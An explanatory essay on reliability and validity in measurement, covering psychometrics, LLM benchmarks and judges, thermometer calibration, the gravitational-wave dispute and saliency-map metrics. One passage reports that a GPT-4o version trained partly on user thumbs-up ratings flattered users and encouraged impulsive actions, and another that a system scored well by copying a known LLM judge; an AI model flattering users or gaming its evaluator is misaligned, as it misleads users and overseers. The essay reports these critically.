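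The second premise applies only to the measure that people use. Suppose that individual raters have a reliability of 0.2, which limits each one's correlation with the target to 0.45. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 20 such raters has a reliability of 0.83, which raises the limit to 0.91. The average reaches that limit if the raters share no bias. An accurate average of noisy raters is consistent with the rule, because the average is the measure and it is reliable.

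Pamela Moss raised a more fundamental challenge in her 1994 article *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* She argued that agreement between readers who score work independently is only one way to justify a judgment. A committee appointing a lecturer, for instance, reads each candidate's whole file, gives more weight to the members who know the field best, and discusses its disagreements. Its members may start with very different opinions and still reach a well-founded decision.

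Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that whether validity requires reliability depends on what "reliability" means. There can be validity without it if the term means only KR-20 or correlations between raters, but not if it means the credibility of the evidence for the intended inference. Readers who accept misleading or fraudulent evidence uncritically may reach a correct conclusion, but only by coincidence.

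Mislevy's second answer preserves the rule by giving "reliability" a meaning that no single coefficient captures. Moss's example is also compatible with a narrower version of the rule, which requires the committee's final decision to be repeatable but not its members' first opinions. Suppose that a second, equally qualified committee read the same files, held its own discussion and usually chose someone else. If one candidate was the best, at least one committee would usually be wrong.

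### When internal consistency and validity diverge

In 1954 Jane Loevinger drew attention to the attenuation paradox, in which making a test's items agree more closely can, beyond some point, make the total score a worse measure. The earlier test had ten questions, each of which half the pupils answered correctly, and a KR-20 of 0.83. This example assumes that ability follows a normal distribution and that each answer depends on ability plus independent normal noise. The table compares this test with two others that have no noise.

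| Ten questions | KR-20 | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty, noisy answers | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Equal difficulty, no noise | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Evenly spread difficulty, no noise | 0.91 | 0.97 |

In the second test, every pupil of above-average ability gets all ten questions right and everyone else gets them all wrong. The scores are perfectly repeatable but only divide the class in two. In the first test, the noise makes pupils just above the average miss some questions, so the totals reflect degrees of ability. Removing the noise raises reliability from 0.83 to 1 but lowers correlation with ability from 0.89 to 0.80.

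The paradox is consistent with the ceiling, which rises from 0.91 to 1.00 while the correlation falls further below it. But it refutes the stronger belief that any increase in reliability improves a test.

The third test has questions of deliberately varied difficulty, so that each additional correct answer marks a higher level of ability. It is the best of the three, although its KR-20 is lower than the second test's. Its correlation with ability exceeds the square root of its KR-20, which is 0.95. This is possible because KR-20, like alpha, can be lower than the reliability. The reliability here is 1, because a retest would give identical scores.

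Items can also differ because the target has several parts. Desai and colleagues note that the five indicators in the Apgar score, which measures a newborn's condition, need not correlate with one another. A designer who kept only the indicators that did correlate would get a higher alpha but might miss a baby in danger. Cronbach and Meehl warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity", and accepted correlations between items as evidence of validity only when the theory of the construct predicts them. They took the same view of retest correlations, because a stable score counts against a measure of something that should change.

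### Why reliability does not imply validity

The equation behind the ceiling also shows why high reliability does not imply high validity. A measure's correlation with its target is the product of √reliability and the correlation between true score and target. Repeated scores provide an estimate of the first factor but no information about the second, which can have any value from −1 to 1. For Borsboom's test, which multiplies an answer by the number of letters in a person's name, the first factor is close to 1 and the second is presumably close to zero for any attribute worth measuring.

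In the spelling test, the handwriting penalty raised the reliability of the marks from 0.75 to 0.80 but lowered their correlation with spelling ability from √0.75, or 0.87, to √0.60, or 0.77. A constant bias does not change the correlation at all, so scale A's average readings would correlate perfectly with the true weights even though all of them would be wrong.

### Validity in the evaluation of AI systems

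*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how creators of language-model benchmarks deal with validity. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Keyword searches, screening by a language model and manual checks reduced these to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, and 29 experts answered a standard list of questions about them.

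| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Contested concepts such as harmlessness accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Few of the papers used statistical tests, so most did not report even the random error in their results.

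The reviewers' reliability was modest. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their average chance-corrected agreement over 30 questions was 0.524. Random mistakes on a yes-or-no question tend to pull a percentage towards 50%, so practices that look rare may be even rarer. The 53.4% figure is also generous, because it includes papers that only argued that their tasks were realistic.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, although some models had probably seen the questions in training. They are less satisfied with treating the scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. This fits Messick's view, since the same scores support one interpretation better than another. Their other examples match his two threats. Examinations that forbid calculators use convenient numbers, so a benchmark that borrows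 their questions leaves out the harder arithmetic on which language models struggle. And 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model can lose marks for formatting even when its answer is correct.

Chehbouni and colleagues criticize LLM judges on similar grounds. They argue that researchers adopted the judges before checking assumptions such as that judges can substitute for human evaluators. Early studies defended this assumption by correlating the judges' scores with human ratings. That is validation against a criterion, and it has the weakness that Cronbach and Meehl described, because few researchers had validated the human ratings. Despite its title, the paper does not report an experiment showing that judges are neither valid nor reliable.

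Sometimes the LLM judge and the human raters were not rating the same thing. In SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, the raters compared five summaries at a time and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. Fluency was defined as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues compared the instructions that three later papers gave to LLM judges. One paper used the original definition of fluency, one used a new definition and one had none. The scales included 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, and the judges scored summaries one at a time or in pairs. If such a judge disagrees with the human ratings, the cause may be the judge, the wording or the scale.

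*Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) discusses search engines and systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. (A different Thomas wrote *Beyond Agreement*.) It distinguishes a system's apparent effectiveness, its score in an evaluation, from its actual effectiveness for the people who use it. Researchers have worked hard to raise scores, but have done much less to find out how closely the scores follow actual effectiveness. Hyperlinks, for example, are extremely useful for ranking web pages, but several teams in early trials of web search concluded that they were no help, because the test tasks did not resemble the way people use the web.

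An evaluation loses its value if the system can copy it. In a 2024 competition, two researchers who knew which LLM judge the organisers were using submitted a system that ranked its results by that judge's output, and it scored well. Thomas and colleagues do not call for a ban on LLM judges, since human judges also make mistakes. They argue that when two evaluations disagree, nobody can say which is wrong without measuring the validity of each. They would measure it against "gold" assessments, made by people who have a real need for the information and enough expertise to judge it.

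Even these can be the wrong criterion. OpenAI used real users' thumbs-up ratings among several signals when it trained and evaluated a version of GPT-4o, and users then found that the model flattered them and encouraged impulsive actions. A user's approval of a reply is not the same as the quality OpenAI wanted.

Thomas and colleagues also state without qualification that an unreliable evaluation cannot be valid, but evidence they cite suggests that this is a matter of degree. In one study, people who judged near-identical documents for the same search agreed with themselves only 76% to 85% of the time. If each document was either relevant or not, and mistakes on the two occasions were independent, at least 8% to 14% of the labels must have been wrong. Labels with that much random error can still be useful, especially when averaged over many searches, although any recurring mistakes would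 add to the error.

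## Validation when there is no certified standard to compare with

A shopkeeper without a certified weight can still check a spring scale against a different kind of instrument, such as an electronic scale, by weighing the same flour on both and seeing whether the readings agree. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) developed this idea into a procedure for psychological tests, which measure traits that have no certified standard.

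Researchers demonstrate both reliability and validity by showing that measurements agree. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by "maximally similar methods", and validity as agreement between attempts by "maximally different methods". Similarity is a matter of degree, so the two are regions on a continuum. An immediate retest is close to the reliability end, because only the time of testing changes. The correlation between two halves of a test is slightly further along, because the halves contain different items. A comparison between a questionnaire and observations of people's behaviour is much nearer the validity end.

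Agreement between two methods can rule out only errors that would have made them disagree. If a marker penalizes untidy handwriting, two handwritten spelling tests could still agree because the penalty affects both. The penalty would not affect a typed test, so agreement between a handwritten and a typed test is better evidence that the marks reflect spelling.

### Traits and methods in one matrix

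A single correlation is hard to interpret, because every score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method used to measure it. If questionnaires on anxiety and ambition correlate at 0.5, anxious people may be more ambitious, or some people may tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske propose measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and correlating every set of scores with every other. They call the result a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Their invented example has three traits and three methods, and this table shows the correlations for two of each.

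| | Trait A, method 1 | Trait B, method 1 | Trait A, method 2 | Trait B, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A, method 1 | (0.89) | | | |
| Trait B, method 1 | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| Trait A, method 2 | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Trait B, method 2 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. When method 1 measures trait A twice, the scores correlate at 0.89. They correlate at 0.57 with method 2's scores for trait A, at 0.51 with method 1's scores for the other trait, and at 0.22 with method 2's scores for the other trait.

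Campbell and Fiske apply four criteria to such a matrix:

1. Different methods of measuring one trait should correlate well above zero. Here they correlate at 0.57.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlation between scores that share neither trait nor method. Here 0.57 is higher than 0.22. The requirement sounds too obvious to mention, but Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed it.
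3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by one method. Method 1 passes narrowly, with 0.57 against 0.51, but method 2 fails, with 0.57 against 0.68.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever methods researchers use. In the full example, A and B always correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the third trait.

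Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity. The other three concern discriminant validity, a measure's ability to distinguish its target from other things.

The matrix also shows how much the method matters. The correlations 0.51 and 0.22 are both between trait A and trait B, so any real relationship between the traits affects both. Only the first comes from measuring both traits with the same method, so if the tests are about equally reliable, the difference reflects how much sharing that method raises the correlation.

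Real data were usually worse than the invented example. In a 1934 study by Truman Kelley and A. C. Krey, schoolchildren rated their classmates' characters, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings had reliabilities of 0.82 for courtesy and 0.80 for honesty, which would satisfy many researchers. But the ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated with each other at 0.74, almost as strongly as each would correlate with a repeat of itself. The ratings correlated with the test scores for the same trait at only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. The test's courtesy scores correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.14, with the ratings of honesty.

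The association test's reliability coefficients were only 0.28 for courtesy and 0.38 for honesty, so random error explains some of the low agreement between methods. Spearman's correction raises that agreement to about 0.27 for courtesy and 0.22 for honesty, which is still low. The same correction raises the correlation between the classmates' ratings of the two traits to 0.91. The children seem to have recorded their general opinion of each classmate twice, which psychologists call a halo effect. Edward Thorndike had inferred one in 1920 from a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices, but he had only common sense as a basis for judging that figure too high.

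The ratings may still have had some value despite Kelley and Krey's figures. Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for methods that fail to agree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The association test was so unreliable that it is weak evidence against the classmates' ratings, and courteous children may really be more honest. A third method, such as observing whether the children handed in money they had found, would help decide between these explanations.

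### Several copies of one newspaper

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that a report in it is true. The copies would agree even if the report were false. Wittgenstein is criticizing a person who tries to check their memory of a train's departure time by picturing the timetable page. If the remembered page comes from the same faulty memory, it cannot confirm the time.

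A second copy of a newspaper can show that a smudged figure in the first was a printing fault. A rival newspaper with its own reporter could also expose a mistake by the first paper's reporter, but not if both papers had printed the same agency story. Agreement between sources is therefore useful only if they could have gone wrong separately, however many agree. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, repeated votes by a single LLM judge were not much better than extra copies of the same newspaper.

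However, a matrix of correlations cannot establish that its methods are independent. Suppose that pupils take handwritten and typed tests of both spelling and punctuation. In every test, ability accounts for 60% of the variance in marks, random error for 20%, and the method for the other 20%, because pupils lose marks for untidy handwriting or clumsy typing. Spelling ability and punctuation ability correlate at 0.5. The table compares two possibilities.

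| Marks that share | Tidiness and typing skill unrelated | Both due to the same carefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ability but not method | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Method but not ability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the right-hand column, the handwritten and typed spelling tests correlate at 0.80, as strongly as two sittings of the same test. Ability still accounts for only 60% of the variance, but a teacher might conclude from this correlation that the typed test had validated the handwritten one. The teacher could not discover the mistake from the matrix, because the same correlations would appear if carefulness had no effect, ability accounted for 80% of the variance, and the two abilities correlated at 0.625.

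The gap between the first and last rows is 0.30 in both columns. Campbell and Fiske recommend looking at this gap because a shared method effect raises both figures equally. They think researchers can usually hope only for evidence of "relative validity", meaning that the scores share something specific to the trait, beyond what the methods have in common.

Campbell and Fiske discuss a case in which students answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance came from a general factor common to all the tests. This factor could be knowledge useful in both subjects, but it could equally be skill at multiple-choice questions, which all the tests used, or differences in the students' motivation. They conclude that nobody can interpret the factor without adding methods and traits that differ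 more.

The way data were collected sometimes shows that two methods were not independent. In a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, teammates' ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.71 with ratings by the assessment staff, but only at 0.46 with the trainees' self-ratings. However, the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own. Campbell and Fiske therefore gave most weight to the comparison between self-ratings and teammates' ratings, although its correlations were lower.

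Knowing how instruments work can also give us reason to believe that they are independent. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that the dense bodies biologists see in cells are real, because electron, fluorescence and several other kinds of microscope all show the same pattern of dots. These microscopes use different physical processes and have different faults, so it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if they all produced the same false pattern. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* points out that people need a theory of light and of microscopes to know that the instruments differ. Early thermometer makers had no such well-established theory.

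### The first thermometer

Checking a thermometer seems to require objects of known temperature, but those temperatures would themselves have to be measured with a thermometer. Hasok Chang examines this problem in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, describes the circle in four steps. Investigators want to measure temperature but cannot observe it directly. They therefore infer it from something they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference requires a law that relates height to temperature. To test that law, they would need to know both the heights and the temperatures.

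Thermometer makers could agree to mark melting ice as 0 and boiling water as 100, and to divide the space between into equal parts, but thermometers filled with different liquids still disagreed between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26. Dividing the scale equally assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms, and at most one of these three liquids could do so.

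In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing measured amounts of hot and cold water. On the 80-degree scale he used, equal amounts of boiling and ice-cold water should mix to 40 degrees. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton objected that mixing experiments were of little use until somebody had established whether this was true, which would require a trustworthy thermometer.

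Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when their construction varied, a property he called comparability. This let him avoid the question of which thermometer was right. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must give the same reading in the same conditions. The table shows some of the results he published in 1847 for mercury thermometers, in degrees Celsius.

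| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference between the mercury thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures because the glass also expands, and different kinds of glass expand by different amounts. Regnault then compared two thermometers filled with air at different densities. At temperatures up to about 340 degrees, their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) stresses that this showed only that the air thermometer "behaved more consistently than its rivals", not that it was correct.

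The test ruled out mercury in glass as a standard at high temperatures unless everyone used the same glass, because two mercury thermometers that differ by 6.5 degrees in the same conditions cannot both be right. Even then, nobody would know which glass to choose. Unlike De Luc, Regnault reached his conclusion without a theory of heat. His main assumption was what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. Neither logic nor experiment can prove this principle, but it is hard to see what measuring temperature would mean without it.

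Regnault had to vary the construction of the thermometers. Ten mercury thermometers made from one batch of glass would probably have agreed closely and passed the test because, like the copies of the newspaper, they would have shared a source of error.

Even perfect comparability could not prove that air thermometers were correct. Suppose someone replaced every reading *t* with *t*²/100. Ice would still melt at 0 and water still boil at 100, but a reading of 50 would become 25. Any two thermometers that agreed before the change would agree after it. Comparability therefore cannot show which of the two scales is right, or whether air expands evenly with temperature. Regnault did not establish that it does, as NYU notes.

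The test might also have failed to single out one type of thermometer. A thermometer filled with sulfuric-acid gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320 degrees. If thermometers filled with that gas had also agreed with each other, both types would have passed the test while giving different temperatures.

Evidence that Regnault had chosen well came later, from theory. William Thomson used thermodynamics to define an absolute temperature scale, and he and James Joule compared air thermometers with it. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that they showed Regnault's instruments agreed with the new scale for practical purposes.

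Even a certified standard depends on comparisons of this kind. From 1889 to 2019, the mass of a platinum-alloy cylinder kept near Paris defined the kilogram (Boyd, *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, 2021). By definition, its mass was always one kilogram. But when metrologists compared it with other prototypes, they found that the masses had changed relative to one another and suspected that the cylinder itself had changed. In the philosopher Eran Tal's account of calibration, metrologists model what affects each instrument, correct for it, and check whether the corrected results agree.

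### The experimenters' regress

Unlike Regnault, who could be confident that his thermometers were measuring something, physicists who built gravitational-wave detectors around 1970 did not know whether any detectable waves were reaching them. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts such waves, but they are extremely weak. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, which should vibrate slightly when a wave passes. According to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, his rate of detection was 1,000 times higher than calculations from the theory implied. Six other experiments detected no waves.

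Either Weber was wrong or the other six detectors were not good enough. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists involved and argued that the experiments alone could not decide between these possibilities. His argument, which he called the experimenters' regress, goes as follows:

1. The correct result of the experiment depends on whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth.
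2. Physicists can find out whether they do only by using a good detector.
3. Physicists can recognise a good detector only by its giving the correct result.
4. They therefore need the correct result to identify a good detector, and a good detector to identify the correct result.

The third premise is the weak point, because people often have another way to recognise a good instrument. Collins himself gives the example of a type of laser that is hard to build. People can tell whether it works without a theory of measurement, because a working one can vaporise concrete.

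Boyd recounts a dispute from the 1660s in which no such sign was available. Christiaan Huygens built his own version of Robert Boyle's air pump. He removed the dissolved air from some water, placed a tube of it inside the pump, and pumped out the surrounding air, but the column of water did not fall. Huygens treated this unexpected effect as the mark of a good pump. Boyle thought it showed that Huygens's pump had left too much air behind. When Huygens visited London in 1663, the Royal Society's pump produced the effect too, but Boyle remained doubtful because there was no gauge to measure how much air was left. The physicist Michael Nauenberg repeated the experiments with a modern pump and concluded in 2015 that seventeenth-century pumps did leave enough air to hold up the water. If he is right, the two pumps agreed because they had the same weakness, and a gauge would have been more useful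 than a second pump.

Collins found that physicists judged the gravitational-wave experiments partly by the experimenters' reputations, personalities and universities. He inferred that they had no scientific criteria that could settle the matter. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten objects that this does not follow, because people may use social criteria even when scientific ones exist.

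Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, rejects the third premise. He argues that physicists can test a detector with a surrogate signal, an artificial signal of known size that stands in for the one they are looking for. In *Doing Much About Nothing* (Franklin, 2004), he describes this as perhaps the most typical way to show that an experiment that found nothing could have detected a signal. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber's own procedure failed to detect such pulses, and the critics also missed them when they analysed their own data his way.

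Weber replied that real gravitational waves might last longer than the artificial pulses, and that his method of analysis was better at finding long ones. The critics then applied his method to their own data and still found no waves. Weber also suggested that a wave might release energy already stored in a bar, which would make the bar more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this by injecting pulses too weak to detect, and in two months none of them became detectable.

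Evidence against Weber also came from a case without surrogate signals, in which he reported simultaneous signals in two detectors although the data had been recorded four hours apart. A method that finds coincidences in such data produces false alarms, whether or not gravitational waves exist.

Collins replied that calibration assumes the surrogate affects the instrument in the same way as the real signal. This is obvious for a voltmeter, because the voltage of a standard battery is the same kind of thing as any other voltage, but it was open to dispute for gravitational waves. One physicist objected that an electrical pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave that acts on the whole bar, and tried to calibrate his detector with the gravitational pull of a small rotating bar instead. Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, argues that Weber could have defended his claim for longer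 if he had refused to accept the electrical calibration. He could have rejected the rotating bar too, because its pull on a nearby detector is not a wave from space. In Collins's view, calibration ended the argument only because the participants agreed on how to interpret it.

Collins is right that a determined critic can reject every surrogate, but calibration replaces a circular question with one that physicists can investigate. They can study whether a pulse shakes a bar as a gravitational wave would without knowing whether any waves are reaching the Earth. A critic who rejects the pulse also has to propose a relevant difference between it and a wave, and others can often test that proposal, as Drever did. Franklin concedes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational-wave case is not typical, because in most experiments the surrogate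 is clearly adequate.

The two also disagree about why most physicists had rejected Weber's claim by 1975. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, emphasises the influence of Richard Garwin, who published a forthright rejection while others were still hedging about what their negative results meant. In a letter to Physics Today, printed as *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, Garwin wrote that Weber's group had published "no credible evidence at all". Franklin thinks the accumulated evidence was enough. In a joint chapter from 2016, Franklin and Collins agree that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component, but they still differ over historical method and the intentions of the people involved. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes the middle position that the experiments alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but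 that physicists also had good reasons to consider the critics more credible than Weber.

The dispute also shows a drawback of Campbell and Fiske's advice to use different methods. If very different detectors had agreed with Weber's, this would have been strong evidence for his results, because the detectors were unlikely to share a fault. But when other detectors disagreed with his, he could blame the differences in design. Peter Kafka and Lise Schnupp therefore made their experiment as similar to Weber's as possible. In 1978 they reported finding no sign of the waves, even when they used a close approximation of his analysis.

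## Metrics of explanation quality for neural networks, where no true explanation is known

Physicists who doubted Weber's results could test a detector by sending a pulse of known energy into it. Researchers who measure the quality of explanations of neural networks rarely have a test signal they trust as much, so several have tested the reliability of their metrics instead.

Most of this work concerns networks that classify images by giving each possible class, such as "ship" or "frog", a probability. A saliency map explains one of these outputs by scoring each pixel's relevance to it. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others divide the output among the pixels by working backwards through the network's layers. Different methods produce different maps for the same image and network, so people need a way to choose between them.

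An explanation metric scores a map or a method. Its target is usually faithfulness, also called fidelity, which means how accurately the explanation reflects what the network does. A common way to test this is to remove pixels. Evaluators replace the pixel that the map ranks as most important with a neutral colour, run the network again, replace the next pixel, and so on. If the map is right, the output should fall quickly. The score is the area over the perturbation curve,

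AOPC = Σ (*f*₀ − *f*ₖ) / (*L* + 1),

where *f*₀ is the network's original output, *f*ₖ is its output after *k* removals, and the sum runs over all *L* removals. Evaluators then average the result over many images.

Suppose a network gives an image a 0.90 probability of showing a ship. Removing three pixels one at a time, in the order one map ranks them, lowers the probability to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The drops from the original are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80, so the AOPC is 1.70/4, or 0.425. Following another map's order lowers the probability only to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.50, for an AOPC of 0.15. The first map is better by this metric.

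Neither map can be checked against a true one, because nobody has one. The network's owner can read every weight, but pixels act together, so their contributions are hard to separate. If a network's output is high only when two particular pixels are both blue, removing either one eliminates the high output, and there is no obvious rule for dividing that output between them. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried to create true maps by generating images from simple rules. This worked only with very simple networks, and the results were a poor guide to what happened with more complex ones. Planting the relevant features in the images does not fully solve the problem either, because a trained network may rely on something else.

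### Images in the role of raters

Tomsett and colleagues had no true maps to compare explanations against, so they could not test the validity of explanation metrics and instead borrowed tests of reliability from psychology. In their analogy, which they call imperfect, the network is the person being tested and each explanation method is a test. Each image is a rater who gives the person all the tests, and the metric is the scoring rule.

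They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 86% of the test images correctly. They made maps for all 10,000 test images with four explanation methods and, as a baseline, with edge detection, which traces the outlines in an image without using the network. They calculated AOPC in two ways, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. When the least important pixels are removed first, a good map should make the output fall slowly, so a low score is better. A third metric was the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the change in output when that pixel alone was replaced. The replacement was either the average colour of the dataset or a random colour.

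| Kind of reliability | What a high value would mean | Statistic | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | a metric ranks the explanation methods in the same order on every image | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Inter-method | images that score well with one explanation method also score well with others | average rank correlation | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Internal consistency | different metrics agree about one method's maps | rank correlation | −0.22 to 0.77 |

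Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often regard an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and every value was well below that. They conclude that the metrics will not rank saliency maps consistently on new images.

This conclusion applies to single images, and averaging over many images reduces the error. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one image's ranking, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.81 for an average over 100 images and 0.998 for an average over 10,000, even at the lowest alpha of 0.04. Consistent with this, the average scores in the experiment had very narrow confidence intervals. A low alpha also does not show that a metric is wrong about single images, because one explanation method may really be better for frogs and another for ships.

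The averages had a different problem, which more images could not fix. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient-times-input scored best if the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP scored best if it was a random colour. When the least important pixels were removed first, the ranking was roughly reversed, with gradient-times-input last and edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition at the top. Edge detection makes its maps without using the network, so a metric that ranks it this highly is a doubtful measure of faithfulness to the network. This flaw can be detected without knowing the true map.

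Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, maps that resemble outlines give low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little information. Second, gradient-times-input and SHAP give negative values to pixels that count against the class, so removal that starts with the "least important" pixels starts with the most negative ones. With this removal order, these methods did worse than a random order on the full set of images, but better than random on the 1,600 images about which the network was least confident.

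If both versions of AOPC measured faithfulness, their scores would correlate negatively, since a good map scores high on one and low on the other. Tomsett and colleagues report positive correlations, from 0.11 to 0.77, and do not mention reversing either score. This is probably because some images are fragile, meaning that the network's output drops a lot whichever pixels are removed, so both scores are high regardless of the map. Fragility would also make the scores of different explanation methods rise and fall together, so a high inter-method correlation might be due more to the images than to the metric.

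Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the first two of these tests to new metrics. They arranged four photographs in a mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes. Their basic metric is the share of positive relevance that falls on the two target photographs. With the network ResNet50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. With a smaller network, alpha stayed below 0.6.

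These values are higher than those from CIFAR-10, but alpha, like any reliability coefficient, depends on how much the things being compared differ. Adding edge detection to the four explanation methods raised Tomsett and colleagues' highest alpha from 0.37 to 0.48, although the metric had not changed. Fresz and colleagues also admit that a method could get a perfect score by marking one pixel in a target photograph, which would not help the user. They write that the whole framework "remains shaky" because there is no ground truth at any level.

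### Small and disruptive perturbations

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call the underlying difficulty the Challenge of Unverifiability. In an evaluation, a network classifies an image, a method explains the classification, and a metric scores the explanation. Researchers can check the classification against a label, but they have no labels for explanations. Because they cannot verify the explanation, they cannot verify its score either. Hedström and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot determine a metric's validity without ground truth, but that they can still study its reliability. They can keep the explanation method and the metric fixed, vary the image or the network, and compare the scores.

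The MetaQuantus procedure uses two kinds of perturbation. A minor perturbation leaves the network's predicted class unchanged, and a disruptive one changes it. For images, the suggested minor perturbation adds random noise of up to 0.001 in either direction, and the disruptive one adds noise between 0 and 1. To perturb the network, the procedure multiplies every weight by a random number centred on 1, with a spread of 0.001 for a minor perturbation and 2 for a disruptive one. A good metric should be resilient to minor perturbations and react to disruptive ones.

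They measure this with two criteria. Intra-consistency compares a metric's scores before and after each of *K* perturbations:

IAC = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_K) / *K*.

Each *d* is the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test of whether the scores moved mainly in one direction, and a low value indicates that they did. A high average *d* is good after a minor perturbation. MetaQuantus subtracts the average from 1 for disruptive perturbations, where a low average is good.

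Inter-consistency is calculated over *N* images and *L* explanation methods:

IEC = Σ *U*ᵢⱼ / (*N* × *L*),

where *U*ᵢⱼ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure on image *i* with method *j*. After a minor perturbation, success means that the method keeps its rank among the others. After a disruptive perturbation, it means that the method's score gets worse. The overall result, meta-consistency, is the plain average of the four components:

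MC = (IAC_minor + IAC_disruptive + IEC_minor + IEC_disruptive) / 4.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on several datasets. On ImageNet they used 206 images and three explanation methods. The table shows six of the metrics. Each figure is the average of the results from the test that perturbs images and the test that perturbs the network.

| Metric | What it scores | IAC minor | IEC minor | IAC disruptive | IEC disruptive | MC |
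|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | how few pixels hold most of the relevance, by entropy | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Sparseness | the same, by the Gini index | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Pixel-Flipping | how fast the output falls as the top pixels go | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | match between relevance and change in output, for random groups of pixels | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
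| Pointing-Game | whether the top pixel lies in a box around the object | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Max-Sensitivity | how little the map changes when the image changes slightly | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The Complexity metric shows that stability can be weak evidence of a metric's quality. In both tests, it ranked the three explanation methods in the same order after every minor perturbation. Yet after disruptive perturbations, its scores got worse in only 22.5% of cases in one test and 12.2% in the other. The ranking probably stayed the same because of differences between the explanation methods. If one method always produces much more concentrated maps than another, a minor perturbation will never reverse their order.

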